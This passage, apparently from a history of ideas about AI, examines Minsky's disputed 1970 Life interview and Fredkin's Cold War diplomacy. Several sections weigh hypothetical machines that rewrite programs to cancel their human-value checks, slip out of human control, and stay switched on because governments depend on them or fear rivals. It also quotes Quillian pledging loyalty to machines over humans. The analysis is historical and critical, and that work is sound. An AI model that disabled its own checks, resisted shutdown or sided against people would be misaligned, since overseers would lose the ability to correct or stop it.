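In his 1991 memoirs, Simon recalled that the CIA had given Kennedy a thick report about a Soviet plot to conquer the world with cybernetics, and that the panel had replied that it was "a fairy story". He joked that the panel had been too honest, because a finding of real danger would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years. Simon was writing almost thirty years later, and the story flatters him, but the panel's scepticism is well documented. He had more faith in thinking machines than almost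 anyone in Washington and expected computers to match the human mind, but he also saw that the Soviets had too few computers to run an economy.

From 1963 ARPA nonetheless paid generously for Project MAC and other American work on artificial intelligence. Gerovitch notes that this funding boost came at the time of the scare, but the timing is weak evidence that the scare caused it. Licklider took over ARPA's computing office in the same month as Ford's interrupted talk, and he had published his reasons for wanting interactive computers two years earlier.

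## Marvin Minsky and the 1970 Life interview

Kennedy's advisers laughed at the idea that Soviet computers would win the Cold War. Eight years later, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) as saying that a human-level machine was three to eight years away, that people might lose control of it, and that the Russians were a reason not to switch it off. Minsky had helped to write the Dartmouth proposal and worked at Project MAC. As soon as he saw the forecast in print, he denied making it, and other researchers also protested about the article. We therefore need to ask whether the article's reasoning is sound and whether it was Minsky's.

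### What Life printed

Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* appeared on 20 November 1970. It described a wheeled robot with a television camera at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. The Defense Department paid for the robot, whose name was actually spelled Shakey. Charles Rosen, who led the project, recalled that his team had spent a month looking for a good name before somebody pointed out that the robot shook "like hell", according to the Computer History Museum.

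In Darrach's account, a scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor, looked into each room until it found the platform, and stopped because its wheels could not climb that high. It then fetched a ramp, pushed it flush against the platform, drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach thought this would challenge a lively four-year-old. With the right equipment, he wrote, the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth.

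He then turned to Minsky, who reportedly said that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers that were "incalculable". This is close to Good's intelligence explosion, except that the machine gets cleverer by studying.

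Darrach checked the forecast with other AI researchers. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and a common answer was "give us 15 years", which would have meant about 1985. He wrote that they all agreed such a machine would come, but he didn't name them. Elsewhere in the article, he reported that many computer scientists, most of them hardware engineers, regarded talk of autonomous computers as "cybernetic hoopla".

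Darrach also reported facts that made the three-year prediction look implausible. The robot understood about 100 words of written English. No program could converse easily on a broad range of subjects, and machines had trouble telling spoken words from noise. That autumn Minsky and Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. The project makes it unlikely that Minsky expected a machine to read Shakespeare within three years.

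Minsky expected benefits at first, because machines could take over routine work and dull thinking and so "rehumanize" people. Simon, whom Darrach also quoted, worried that the work ethic might crumble too fast and leave people with "the diseases of leisure". Minsky reportedly had much greater worries. He said that man's "limited mind" might be unable to control such "immense mentalities", and that there was no guarantee the machines would act in human interests unless people provided one.

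Such a safeguard would be hard to provide. Programmers could have a computer test every important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the test. Darrach added that it could do this without malice. He suggested that a computer running the economy or the nuclear defences might cancel the test because it had come to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Wiener's war machine had gone wrong in a similar way.

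The researchers at Project MAC also expected that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one able to design a better computer, and so on indefinitely. Minsky reportedly said, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." He said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance", and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

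Butler's machines also kept people much like pets, but only because the machines still needed them. The machines described in Life could program and design themselves, so they would not need people, which is presumably why people would have to be lucky to be kept.

### The switch and the Russians

Darrach asked why nobody would simply unplug a machine that got out of hand. Minsky answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its whole economy would be like "cutting off its food supply." He added that the Russians were "only about three years behind us" in AI, and that with the American system off, "they would have us at their mercy."

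Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A government puts a machine in charge of its defence or its economy, because the machine does the job better than people.
2. People lose the ability to do the job themselves.
3. The machine starts to do things the government does not want.
4. The government can still switch it off, but the country would then stop working.
5. A hostile country whose own machine is still running would take advantage.
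6. The government therefore leaves the machine on.

The first answer, about the food supply, is Butler's argument from dependence and would hold even if the world contained only one country, while the second requires a rival. Wiener thought the operators might not know when to use the switch, and Good, in the same year as the Life article, imagined a machine that chose operators who would not want to use it. In Minsky's version, the operators know that something is wrong and are free to act, but have a sensible reason not to. Cade had argued in 1966 that competition would force governments to hand power to machines, and Minsky's argument explains why they might be unable to take it back.

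It does not prove that they never would. Let p be the chance that the machine, left on, causes a disaster of cost D. Let C be the damage from switching it off, q the chance that a rival then attacks or blackmails the country, and L the loss if that happens. A government that weighs these costs should switch the machine off when

pD > C + qL

Suppose that C is 5 per cent of D, L is half of D, and q is 40 per cent. A government without a rival should then act once the chance of disaster passes 5 per cent, while one with a rival should wait until it passes 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, but rivalry would raise the risk a government will accept whatever numbers were used. If disaster becomes nearly certain, switching off is still the better choice, unless the government thinks Russian control would be about as bad.

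That is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would know p. The best time to switch off a dangerous machine is early, when people have only vague doubts about it and still remember how to manage without it. But vague doubts are the ones a government with a rival would be most inclined to ignore.

The figure of three years fits badly with the rest of what Minsky reportedly said. If a machine goes from average intelligence to incalculable powers in less than a year, a three-year lead is enormous. The Americans would see the danger long before the Russians had anything comparable, and would have time to switch their machine off and start again. The Russian lag would matter only if the machine became dangerous after the Russians had caught up. The threat could instead come from ordinary Soviet missiles aimed at a country whose defences had just shut down, but then it would make no difference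 how good the Russians were at AI.

Nuclear deterrence weakens the argument further. In 1970 American submarines could have destroyed the Soviet Union without help from an intelligent machine. As long as human crews can retaliate, a country that switches off its computer may be poorer and more confused, but it is not at anyone's mercy. The conclusion holds only if a country has given the machine control of its missiles and kept none under human control.

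Minsky and Papert seem to have seen this. Darrach reported that they believed people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. The line about pets comes just after. In context, it is a warning about what could happen if people ignored this advice, and it gives no date.

The same reasoning applies in Moscow. If both machines were dangerous, each country would be safer if they were both off, but neither would want to go first. The superpowers were already negotiating limits on missiles, which they could count by satellite. They could not have seen from a satellite whether a computer in a basement was running, so an agreement about machines would have been harder to check, though inspectors might have helped.

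It is also unclear where the three-year figure came from. A Soviet chess program had beaten an American one in 1967, but Soviet programmers had so few computers that the gap in equipment was probably wider than three years. A laboratory that depended on Pentagon money also had a reason to say that the Russians were close behind.

In a 1987 newspaper interview, Hans Moravec, by then a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, made the same argument with business competitors in place of the Russians. The communication scholar Sue Curry Jansen quotes the interview in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022). People might keep the machines as slaves for a long time, Moravec said, but more and more decisions would pass to them "because of the competitiveness". This version is in some ways stronger because it doesn't require a war; a company that switches off its best machine can lose its customers within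 months.

### The protests

Muehlhauser collected the objections to the article from histories of AI. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote one of them, reported that the AI community felt it was the victim of "outright lies". She quoted Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach. Raphael said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach had never seen the robot perform because the team was switching computer systems during his whole visit.

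Raphael's account of the visit is plausible. His 1976 book *The Thinking Computer*, which the online history *Shakey* draws on, dated the robot's first version to late 1969 and its second to the end of 1971, so a changeover in 1970 fits. But Darrach did not invent the task. The online history reproduces photographs from 7 October 1969 of Shakey using a ramp to reach a block, and SRI International's *Shakey* mentions a 24-minute film of the demonstrations made that year. Darrach may have watched the film and written as if he had seen the demonstrations in person.

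Other mistakes are beyond dispute. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". The claim about exploring the moon was absurd, since the real Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors", according to the historian Daniel Crevier. The wrong names show only carelessness, and a careless reporter can still quote someone correctly. But if Raphael was right that Darrach described a demonstration that never took place, there is little reason to trust any sentence that rests on Darrach's word alone.

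Crevier wrote that Minsky "vehemently denied" the forecast when he saw it in print, and McCorduck that he wrote a long rebuttal. The timing counts in his favour, because the forecast had not yet failed, though he could still have denied it out of embarrassment at how it looked to his colleagues. Muehlhauser did not know whether a copy of the rebuttal survives, so it is unclear how much of the article Minsky rejected. The accounts Muehlhauser quotes single out the forecast, and none of them mentions the switch, the Russians or the pets.

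Minsky repeated the denial in the 1990s, in an interview titled "Scientist on the Set" that Stork published in *HAL's Legacy*, a book about the computer in the film *2001*. He called the forecast "made up" and said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's "realism", the view that with hard work an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. This is weaker evidence than the original protest, because Muehlhauser found no instance of Minsky endorsing such a range before 1981, and Minsky had published much bolder forecasts before 1970.

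At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. He bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Minsky's later estimates were far longer. In an undated conversation on a web page by Ireson-Paine, when asked how long machine intelligence would take to catch up with and surpass people, he said between 100 and 500 years.

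| Year | What Minsky said would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence (Life's version, which he denied) | Three to eight years |
| 1981 | Somebody builds a truly intelligent machine | Four to 400 years, quoting McCarthy |
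| Undated | Machine intelligence catches up with people | 100 to 500 years |

The Life forecast is much earlier than Minsky's 1967 statement, which pointed to the early 1990s if a generation is about 25 years. Nothing between 1967 and 1970 gave him reason to bring the date forward by fifteen years or more, so he probably did not offer "three to eight years" as a considered forecast. He may have said something looser, perhaps about what could happen if everything went well, and Darrach may have made it more precise. The colleagues' estimate of 15 years is easier to believe because it agrees with what Simon had published, though it comes from the same reporter.

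Darrach's claim that everyone agreed about the machine also needs correcting, because at least one of the field's most respected researchers had not expected a successor soon. In 1963 Claude Shannon, another author of the Dartmouth proposal, considered what people would do if machines became smarter and started to take over. Judging from the "I.Q. level" of existing machines, he wrote, that bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all". He expected great advances in programming over the next ten or twenty years, but thought that simulating a brain would have to wait for discoveries about how brains work.

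The switch-off argument is harder to judge than the forecast. Nobody is known to have denied it specifically, and a reporter would be unlikely to invent such particular reasoning. However, Minsky's other statements from the period quoted here contain nothing like it, and a journalist writing for American readers in 1970 would have welcomed a line about the Russians. The interview is good evidence that the argument was in print by then, in a magazine with millions of readers, but only moderate evidence that Minsky believed it.

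The quotations changed further after they were published. American Heritage (2001) quotes Minsky as adding to his 1967 forecast that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". In Life, he did not mention ten years, and he described being kept as pets as the lucky outcome.

### Choosing sides

Darrach asked Minsky whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. "And why not?" Minsky replied, adding that the brain was just a computer that happened to be "made out of meat". Darrach noticed that he was smiling. But when the conversation turned to the Pentagon officials who paid for the research, Minsky said he had warned them "again and again" that they were all getting into "very dangerous country", and that they did not seem to understand.

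These remarks can be reconciled. Minsky's "Why not?" may mean only that no law of nature reserves first place for humans, which a person can believe while hoping that humans keep it. It may also mean that nobody should mind if they lose it. Darrach's report does not settle which he meant.

The clearest statement of preference came from another researcher, Ross Quillian, who worked on computer memory. Darrach ended with Quillian, whom he considered one of the best-balanced men in the field and expected to cheer him up. Quillian hoped that people and the ultimate machines would work together without conflict. If they could not, he said, people might have to choose sides, and he knew which he would take: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise."

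Quillian was talking about whom to support, which went beyond Minsky's talk of what might happen. His principle has some appeal. If people matter because they think, rather than because they are made of protein, then a thinking machine should matter too. Kolmogorov had similarly argued that what a being is made of should not decide whether it is alive.

But Quillian cannot choose a side from this principle alone, because humans are intelligent life too. In a war between people and machines, both sides would have a claim on his loyalty. To prefer the machines, he needs a further premise, such as that more intelligent beings matter more, which few people would accept if they applied it to one another. He also did not say who started the war, and a person who grants machines full moral standing can still side with people the machines are attacking.

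Consciousness also matters here. In the same year, Good gave a world of unconscious machines a value of zero, however clever the machines were. Quillian may have meant "life" to imply consciousness, but he did not say so. The quotation comes only from Darrach, and Quillian may not have phrased it quite this way. Muehlhauser's account of the protests records none from Quillian, which is weak evidence that the quotation is accurate.

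In the 1980s Gary Drescher, another AI researcher, made a more careful case for the machines. Jansen takes his remarks from the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who interviewed him. Drescher said that people always imagine pulling the plug as the act that saves the world, but in real life "it will probably be the other way around". He thought people would create conscious beings and then want to unplug them for disagreeing. If he was right, a government would have a moral reason to hesitate before turning a machine off, as well as Minsky's political one. The moral reason applies only if the machine is conscious, which a government might find very hard to tell.

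### "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?"

Minsky wrote again about machines succeeding humanity, this time under his own name, in a 1994 essay for Scientific American, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* It is better evidence of his opinions than anything in Life. The opening, reprinted in Afflictor's *Marvin Minsky*, is about illness and death. Everyone wants wisdom and wealth, he wrote, but health often fails first. He argued that to live longer and think better, people will have to change their bodies and brains, beginning with replacements for worn-out parts.

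According to the quotation collection *Marvin Minsky*, he answered yes to the question in the title, but added that the robots would be our children.

In 1994 Minsky welcomed the idea of machines succeeding humanity. The machines in the 1970 Life interview were separate from people and might take control from them, but now he described people turning into the machines a part at a time, so no takeover would be needed. Bernal had imagined something similar in 1929. Minsky had been moving toward this view for some years. Jansen quotes him from a 1986 book as saying that "people will get fed up with bodies after a while".

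Calling the robots children makes the prospect sound friendly but doesn't show that it would be. Human children usually share some of their parents' values through heredity and upbringing, but they still sometimes neglect their parents. A machine has only the values its builders manage to give it. The gradual route also does nothing about the danger described in Life. A computer that runs a country's defences would not have developed from a human brain, and a government might build one long before surgeons could replace a worn-out memory.

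Minsky's opinion of how fast machines would develop changed less than his dates. In 1985 he wrote that speed distinguishes intelligence: evolution took "a trillion bird-years" to develop flight, while people took only hundreds of person-years. In the undated conversation he said that intelligent evolution might do in a few hundred years what ordinary evolution does in trillions. He still believed that minds could work vastly faster than natural selection, but a few hundred years is much longer than the few months that Life had reported.

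### Publicity for the field

Jansen first published her criticism of such talk in 2002 and reissued it twenty years later with a new introduction. She studied what she calls the parascientific writing of AI, the manifestos, interviews and descriptions in which researchers explained their work to outsiders. She compares these to corporate mission statements. They were partly public relations, aimed at government sponsors, other scientists, journalists and the public, and they always promised that a breakthrough was near.

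In her view, the talk of evolution also let the scientists appear as mere messengers of a superior intelligence that was coming anyway, so nobody needed to ask about their ambitions or about the military, political and economic interests behind the research. She also thinks this talk was a kind of masculine display, a way of claiming that one's own science was bigger than anyone else's. She retells laboratory folklore in which Minsky, Wiener, von Neumann and others claimed descent from the rabbi of Prague who was said to have brought a clay figure, the Golem, to life. Darrach used the same image when he wrote that the godsend might become a Golem.

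Some of the evidence supports her strongly. In 1982 Patrick Winston, a leading figure in AI at MIT, admitted to Fortune that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Muehlhauser quotes this remark. On its page about Shakey, SRI still repeats Life's description of the robot as the first electronic person, despite Raphael's complaints about the article.

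The Life interview is an awkward example of promotion. The researchers protested about it, which they would be unlikely to do if it had promoted their work successfully. It also told readers that machines may enslave them and that they had been too dim to understand the warnings, which is a strange way to promote research. Jansen could reply that frightening stories advertise power as well as hopeful ones do, and that the line about the Russians was exactly the kind of remark that would encourage a Pentagon official to provide funding. Those points are fair, but if alarm, hope, boasting and denial all count as promotion, it is hard to imagine anything a researcher could have said that would not.

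She exaggerates when she writes that expressions of self-doubt are hard to find in this literature. Licklider and Good both admitted how unsure they were of their dates, and Shannon doubted that the problem would ever arise. Popular anthologies mostly include the confident statements, so a reader who relies on these anthologies will get the impression she describes.

The best reply to Jansen is that a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. A researcher who wants money has a reason to exaggerate, which is grounds for doubting his predicted dates, especially those in Life. But anyone can check the steps of the switch-off argument without knowing who paid for the laboratory. The argument fails if a country keeps people who can run its defences by hand, and has some force otherwise. Jansen is better at explaining why such claims found sponsors and readers than at showing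 which of them were wrong. She did not set out to judge AI as a science, which she wrote was beyond her expertise.

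## Edward Fredkin on artificial intelligence and relations between the superpowers

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023), a friend of Minsky's who directed Project MAC in the early 1970s, ranked the arrival of artificial intelligence with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. He also feared nuclear war so much that he bought a Caribbean island with that danger in mind. In 1984 he took his own plan for easing tensions between the superpowers to Moscow. Much of what is known about him comes from stories he told decades later, but letters and government memos from 1984 and 1985 survive.

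### Three events of equal importance

In a speech in June 1995, the inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted Fredkin as saying that there are "three events of equal importance": the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and the appearance of artificial intelligence (*Turing’s Prophecy*, Kurzweil 2001). Kurzweil did not say when or where Fredkin had said this, and he cut the quotation in several places, so some of the reasoning may be missing. But Fredkin had held similar views for decades. His friend, the physicist Stephen Wolfram, writes in *Programmer of the Universe* that Fredkin ended a 1963 article on time-sharing with a vision of AI taking over from humans.

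In the passage Kurzweil quotes, Fredkin said that he liked humans and was glad to be one. He did not feel bad that machines already dug ditches better than people and lifted heavier loads. Now an "intellectual steam hammer" threatened intellectuals, but he thought they need not worry, because it was "kind of far fetched" to suppose that people must be the best in the universe.

Like Simon's comparison with Copernicus and Darwin, this addresses hurt pride but not loss of control. A crane can lift more than any person, but a person decides what it lifts. A machine that surpassed people intellectually might make that decision better too. Fredkin also mentioned John Henry, the railway worker of American legend, who is an odd choice for reassurance because he dies from the effort of beating a steam hammer in a race.

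### Physics, life and thought as information

Fredkin's ranking followed from a larger theory. The journalist Robert Wright, who visited Fredkin on his island, reports in *Did the Universe Just Happen?* (1988) that Fredkin saw three great philosophical questions: how the universe works, what life is, and what thinking, memory and consciousness are. Fredkin believed that information processing was central to all three.

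For physics, he proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change together according to one rule. Each cell looks at its own state and the states of its neighbours to find its next state. One of Fredkin's favourite rules uses a cell and its four nearest neighbours. The cell turns on if an odd number of these five were on a moment before, and otherwise turns off. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the new value c′ of the cell at position (x, y) is

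c′(x, y) = c(x, y) + c(x+1, y) + c(x−1, y) + c(x, y+1) + c(x, y−1)  (mod 2)

where "mod 2" means that an odd total counts as 1 and an even total as 0. Suppose that only one cell is on. After one step there are five, in the shape of a cross. After two steps the arms of the cross have gone out and five separate cells are on, one in the original place and one two squares away in each direction. The rule has made five copies of the starting cell, and with more steps it does the same for any larger pattern, although the rule itself contains no instruction to copy anything.

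Fredkin thought a rule about as simple as this one governed the whole universe in three dimensions, and that an electron was just a pattern of bits. He had not found the rule, and even a flat grid with five-cell neighbourhoods has 2³² possible rules, about 4 billion.

Fredkin's account of life was less controversial. DNA stores information digitally, and a process turns that information into a creature, so he called a mouse "a big, complicated informational process". He regarded thought as information processing at a still higher level.

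On this theory, each of the three events starts a new kind of information processing. But thinking began with animals and people, so the third event should apparently be the first brain, not the first intelligent computer. Fredkin needed another premise to count AI as the third event. He probably relied on his belief, which Wright also reports, that people can mechanize intelligence without limit. Brains would then have an early, limited form of intelligence that computers could extend indefinitely. His belief is about as doubtful as Good's certainty about an intelligence explosion, and Kolmogorov had suspected that machines would have limits.

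Fredkin's view of AI does not depend on his theory that the universe is a computer. Minsky called him "Einstein-like", and the physicist Richard Feynman thought him brilliant, but according to Wright neither man was ever convinced of the theory. Philip Morrison, a physicist at MIT, reportedly said that if Fredkin had been a cheese merchant he would have thought the universe was a big cheese. Minsky did think that the brain was a computer, and Fredkin's view of AI requires only that.

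The history of this theory also gives a reason to be cautious about Fredkin's memory. He told Wolfram that he had simulated the odd-number rule in 1961, and Wolfram repeated this in a book. Wolfram later searched the archives and found a 25-page paper from 1969 which suggested that Fredkin had not yet run any cellular automata seriously. The earliest mention of the rule that Wolfram could find was in a student's report from June 1970. He concluded that the 1961 date was almost certainly wrong.

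### From fighter pilot to Project MAC

Fredkin's parents were Russian immigrants who had met in Los Angeles. He left Caltech in 1954, during his second year, and joined the Air Force. He told Hendrie (2006), in *Oral History of Ed Fredkin*, that he joined because he wanted to fly and the Army would otherwise have drafted him. He qualified as a fighter pilot after the fighting in Korea had ended. The Air Force then made him an intercept controller, guiding fighters towards enemy bombers. In 1956 it sent him to Lincoln Laboratory to help test SAGE, the computerized air-defence system.

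Like Newell, Fredkin came to computing through the defence against Soviet bombers. The air-defence software was a year late. Hagar (2016), in *Ed Fredkin and the Physics of Information*, writes that the airmen were supposed to spend the year learning about computers, and that all of them except Fredkin dropped out of the classes within a week. Hagar relied mainly on interviews with Fredkin, so the detail about the others may be exaggerated. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Fredkin helped with emergency programming to calculate its orbit.

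He left the Air Force in 1958 and went to work for Licklider at a consulting firm near Boston. He then started a company that used computers to read data from film, including film of radar screens tracking missiles. When the company sold shares to the public in January 1969, his holding was worth more than $10 million. MIT hired him as a visiting professor in 1968 and soon gave him a permanent professorship, although he had no degree. He directed Project MAC from 1971 to 1974.

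In 1972 Fredkin, then director of Project MAC, formed a group called the Army to End the War, which hoped to stop the fighting in Vietnam by organising citizens to threaten a run on the banks. The Pentagon paid for most of Project MAC's work, and Wolfram remarks that the group did not fit well with this funding.

### The $100,000 chess prize

Fredkin was rich enough to back his opinions about AI with money, unlike most researchers. He offered $100,000 to the creators of the first program to beat a world chess champion, and smaller sums for progress toward that goal. Wolfram dates the prize to 1980. Wright, writing in 1988, thought Fredkin had founded it more than ten years earlier, and added that Fredkin hoped to raise it to $1 million. The prize fund paid out $5,000 in 1981 and $10,000 in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue team won the $100,000 in 1997.

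Fredkin also paid for a prize in automatic theorem-proving, which the American Mathematical Society administered. The top award was for a "substantial" theorem in which a computer had played a major role. Nobody ever claimed it, and the society withdrew it after the money ran low. Unlike Simon, Fredkin set no deadline for success in chess or mathematics, so he was less likely to be proved wrong. The prizes show that he thought the goals were within reach, but they reveal little about what he expected machines to do after winning at chess.

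### The island and the Bratislava conference

In 1970 Fredkin bought Moskito Island, about 125 acres in the British Virgin Islands. He later told Wolfram that he had thought it was close enough to the tropics to escape the fallout from a nuclear war. Wolfram notes that current models do not support this. Fredkin is the only source for this motive, and he may also have had other reasons for buying the island, which had a hotel, a restaurant and good beaches.

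His efforts to prevent a war are better documented. On 10 August 1984 Fredkin (1984) wrote to McCarthy about a plan he had discussed in the Soviet Union with Guri Marchuk, a deputy premier responsible for science. Relations were bad, and two years earlier McCarthy (1982) had written to Marchuk that contacts between them had become few. The plan was for Fredkin and Marchuk to organise a conference on AI and robotics in Bratislava, Czechoslovakia, about 40 miles from Vienna, with American, European, Japanese and Eastern-bloc researchers.

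They would plan the conference in full but hold it only if the Soviet government took a step that mattered to Western scientists, such as letting the computer scientist Alexander Lerner emigrate or settling the case of Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist it had exiled to the closed city of Gorky. The Westerners could then respond immediately with a friendly gesture. Fredkin enclosed a form on which McCarthy could choose his conditions for coming, from none at all to "some event" that Fredkin judged sufficient.

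The scheme was a sensible response to a common problem in negotiation, where neither side wants to make a concession and get nothing back. But the Soviet government had refused for years to release Sakharov, and it was unlikely to make such a large concession in return for something as minor as a week of presentations on robotics.

The same letter contains the best evidence that Fredkin wanted an international AI laboratory. He suggested holding the conference at an institute that had opened in Bratislava in 1982, with about 25 scientists from socialist countries, and he listed "general discussions on an International Center for Research in Artificial Intelligence" among the topics. He did not say who would pay for the new centre, who would work there or whether it would publish all its findings.

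He did not say what the centre was for, either. Its purpose may have been to stop any single power from controlling the technology. Fredkin gave a similar reason for his other work in Moscow. He told Wolfram that he had given a talk at the Kremlin and convinced the audience that he wanted to make the world safer by balancing the technical abilities of East and West. But this is his own later account, and it concerns computers in general.

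If the centre did have this purpose, it would have needed to do more than share its results. Good had proposed in 1962 that the United Nations run a single ultraintelligent machine. A shared laboratory would serve a similar purpose only if no government had a better one of its own. If both superpowers had sent researchers to Bratislava but kept their best people at home on secret projects, both would have learned what the centre knew, and either could still have got ahead. To prevent that, they would have had to agree to limit their own research and allow inspections, which would have been much harder to arrange than a conference.

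The letter doesn't explain why nobody built the centre. The most likely reason is that the discussions about it depended on a conference, which depended on the Soviet government. Lerner first applied to emigrate in 1971 and was still waiting in 1987. JTA's *Scientists Ask for Lerner's Permit* reports that hundreds of computer scientists at an AI conference in Seattle appealed on his behalf that year. But Mikhail Gorbachev had let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, which met one of the conditions in Fredkin's letter. By then Fredkin had left MIT, and he may have moved on to other things.

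### A private plan for two governments

Fredkin flew back to Moscow at the end of August 1984. The Reagan Library's *Fredkin Computer Exports to USSR*, a file kept by Jack Matlock of the National Security Council, shows that the White House knew about the trip. According to a memo in the file, Vice President George Bush telephoned Sakharov's stepdaughter, Tanya Yankelevich, on 25 August, and she asked whether Fredkin might find out what the Soviets would want in exchange for Sakharov.

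Fredkin had no official position, but he seldom let that stop him. He told Hendrie that as a boy he had got past a guard at a concert hall by walking in as if he belonged there, and that he had used the same method ever since. In Moscow he met Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, and Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on America. He reported to Matlock that Velikhov had been sympathetic but that he had met "pessimism" from others, because each government was waiting for the other to move first.

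On 13 September he wrote an appeal to the governments of the United States and the Soviet Union, headed "A Concerned Citizen, Planet Earth". He argued that a species cannot have a will of its own, so humanity will survive only if individual people want it to. They have to act, he wrote, because governments had never managed to avoid war. He thought relations between the two countries resembled those that had led to earlier wars, and that new discoveries had made war more terrible but no less likely.

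His main proposal was to judge every question first by its consequences for humanity and only then by those for one's own country. He pointed out that patriots already put their country ahead of themselves, and he saw no reason why countries could not put the world ahead of themselves. Otherwise, he wrote, the Russians might all die three minutes before the Americans, who would enjoy three minutes as the "winner". The comparison is imperfect, because a patriot who makes sacrifices can usually count on laws that make his neighbours do their share. A country that puts the world first has no such assurance about its rival, which is why the superpowers remained in a standoff.

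Fredkin tried to get around this by starting with something small. He paired Sakharov with Leonard Peltier, a Native American activist whom an American court had convicted of murdering two FBI agents and whose case the Soviet press often raised. The plan went roughly as follows:

1. Each government tones down its public statements about the other's prisoner.
2. A neutral visitor goes to see Sakharov, another goes to see Peltier, and both take photographs with a Polaroid camera.
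3. The visitors report only the plain facts to the press, and each government announces that it is satisfied with the other's account.
4. Private talks begin on a solution, and the public restraint continues for as long as the talks make progress.

Fredkin was willing to be either visitor, or both. An outline he had sent Matlock a few days earlier required only Washington to keep quiet and did not mention Peltier, so he had evidently made the plan more even-handed after talking to the Russians.

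The plan's weakness is that the Soviet government would get American silence in exchange for a few photographs, while Sakharov stayed in Gorky. Fredkin believed that public criticism raised tensions and so made war more likely. Yankelevich drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the recent release of photographs of the Sakharovs, telling Bush it showed that the Soviets were susceptible to pressure. The pairing was also unequal, because Peltier had at least had a trial, whereas the Soviet government had exiled Sakharov without one.

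### Personal computers as printing presses

Fredkin had more success with computers. He told Matlock that the Academy of Sciences was thinking of spending several billion dollars on personal computers and wanted to try out 100 IBM machines, which Fredkin's company would supply. Soviet officials had to register every device that could print or copy a document. Fredkin argued that millions of personal computers with printers would make this control impossible, so selling them served America's long-term interests. If Washington approved the 100 machines within days or weeks, he said, he could use the gesture to get the Soviets to listen to him about Sakharov. He offered to give up his profit because he did not want to make money from Sakharov's situation.

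On 8 September Matlock replied that he found the argument about Soviet society "quite persuasive" but that no official could promise preferential treatment. American intelligence analysts also gave Fredkin some support. In a 1985 assessment in the Reagan Library file, they described a computer with a printer as a printing press and thought that the prospect of millions of them alarmed the Soviet leadership. But Fredkin's business proposal to the Soviet trade ministry included a factory for making personal computers, and the analysts considered the transfer of a complete factory the most serious threat to American interests. It would have taught Soviet industry how to make the parts, some of which could be used in weapons.

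Fredkin seems to have told each side what it most wanted to hear. He told Washington that the computers would weaken the Soviet state, and Moscow that they would help it catch up. Both claims could have been true, but a Soviet official who read the letter to Matlock would have had good reason to cancel the order.

In May 1985 Fredkin and Velikhov proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union develop educational software together. If the two countries agreed on technical standards, a single good program could serve more than 100 million students. Fredkin and Velikhov also hoped the joint work would lessen tensions. They suggested starting with a meeting of six people from each country.

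The American government was still wary of much smaller projects. Fredkin's company applied for licences to send IBM computers to eleven institutes of the Academy and the newspaper Pravda. The Commerce Department approved nine of the twelve applications. In July 1985 it objected to the other three, which covered 13 machines, on the grounds that the institutes also did military research. Three of those machines were for the Academy's cybernetics council, which Berg had once led. According to Wolfram, Fredkin eventually shipped some computers to Moscow. Fredkin is the only source for his most dramatic story about his influence there, that Gorbachev read a 40-page report of his and cancelled the Soviet copies of IBM's large computers.

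### Calm about machines, alarmed about governments

Fredkin could consistently fear nuclear war and feel relaxed about machines surpassing humans. In the 1984 appeal he objected to war because it would kill people who wanted to live, not because humanity would lose first place, which is a much smaller loss than death. The statement about three events has no date, but he probably held both opinions at the same time, because he expressed similar confidence in machines in 1963 and again to Wright in 1988.

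Fredkin's calm about AI is harder to defend once governments own the machines. He wrote in 1984 that some people put their nation's victory ahead of the survival of mankind. If he was right about them, and right that people can mechanize intelligence without limit, such people might one day control far more intelligence than anyone before them. They might also refuse to turn off a dangerous machine for fear of a rival, as Minsky had reportedly argued in *Life*. Fredkin therefore had more reason than most of his colleagues to worry about AI.

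Fredkin may have thought that war was more urgent, since the missiles already existed and the intelligent machines did not. He may also have seen the international centre as his answer, but neither the letter to McCarthy nor the appeal supports this. The letter treats AI as an ordinary science that people from hostile countries could discuss in the same room, and the appeal does not mention computers. In 1984 and 1985 Fredkin connected computers with the Cold War more often than anyone else discussed here, but he nearly always presented them as a way to improve relations. The strategic danger in these documents is that Soviet laboratories would use the computers for military work, which was the concern of American officials.

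## What surveys of researchers show, and how the forecasts turned out

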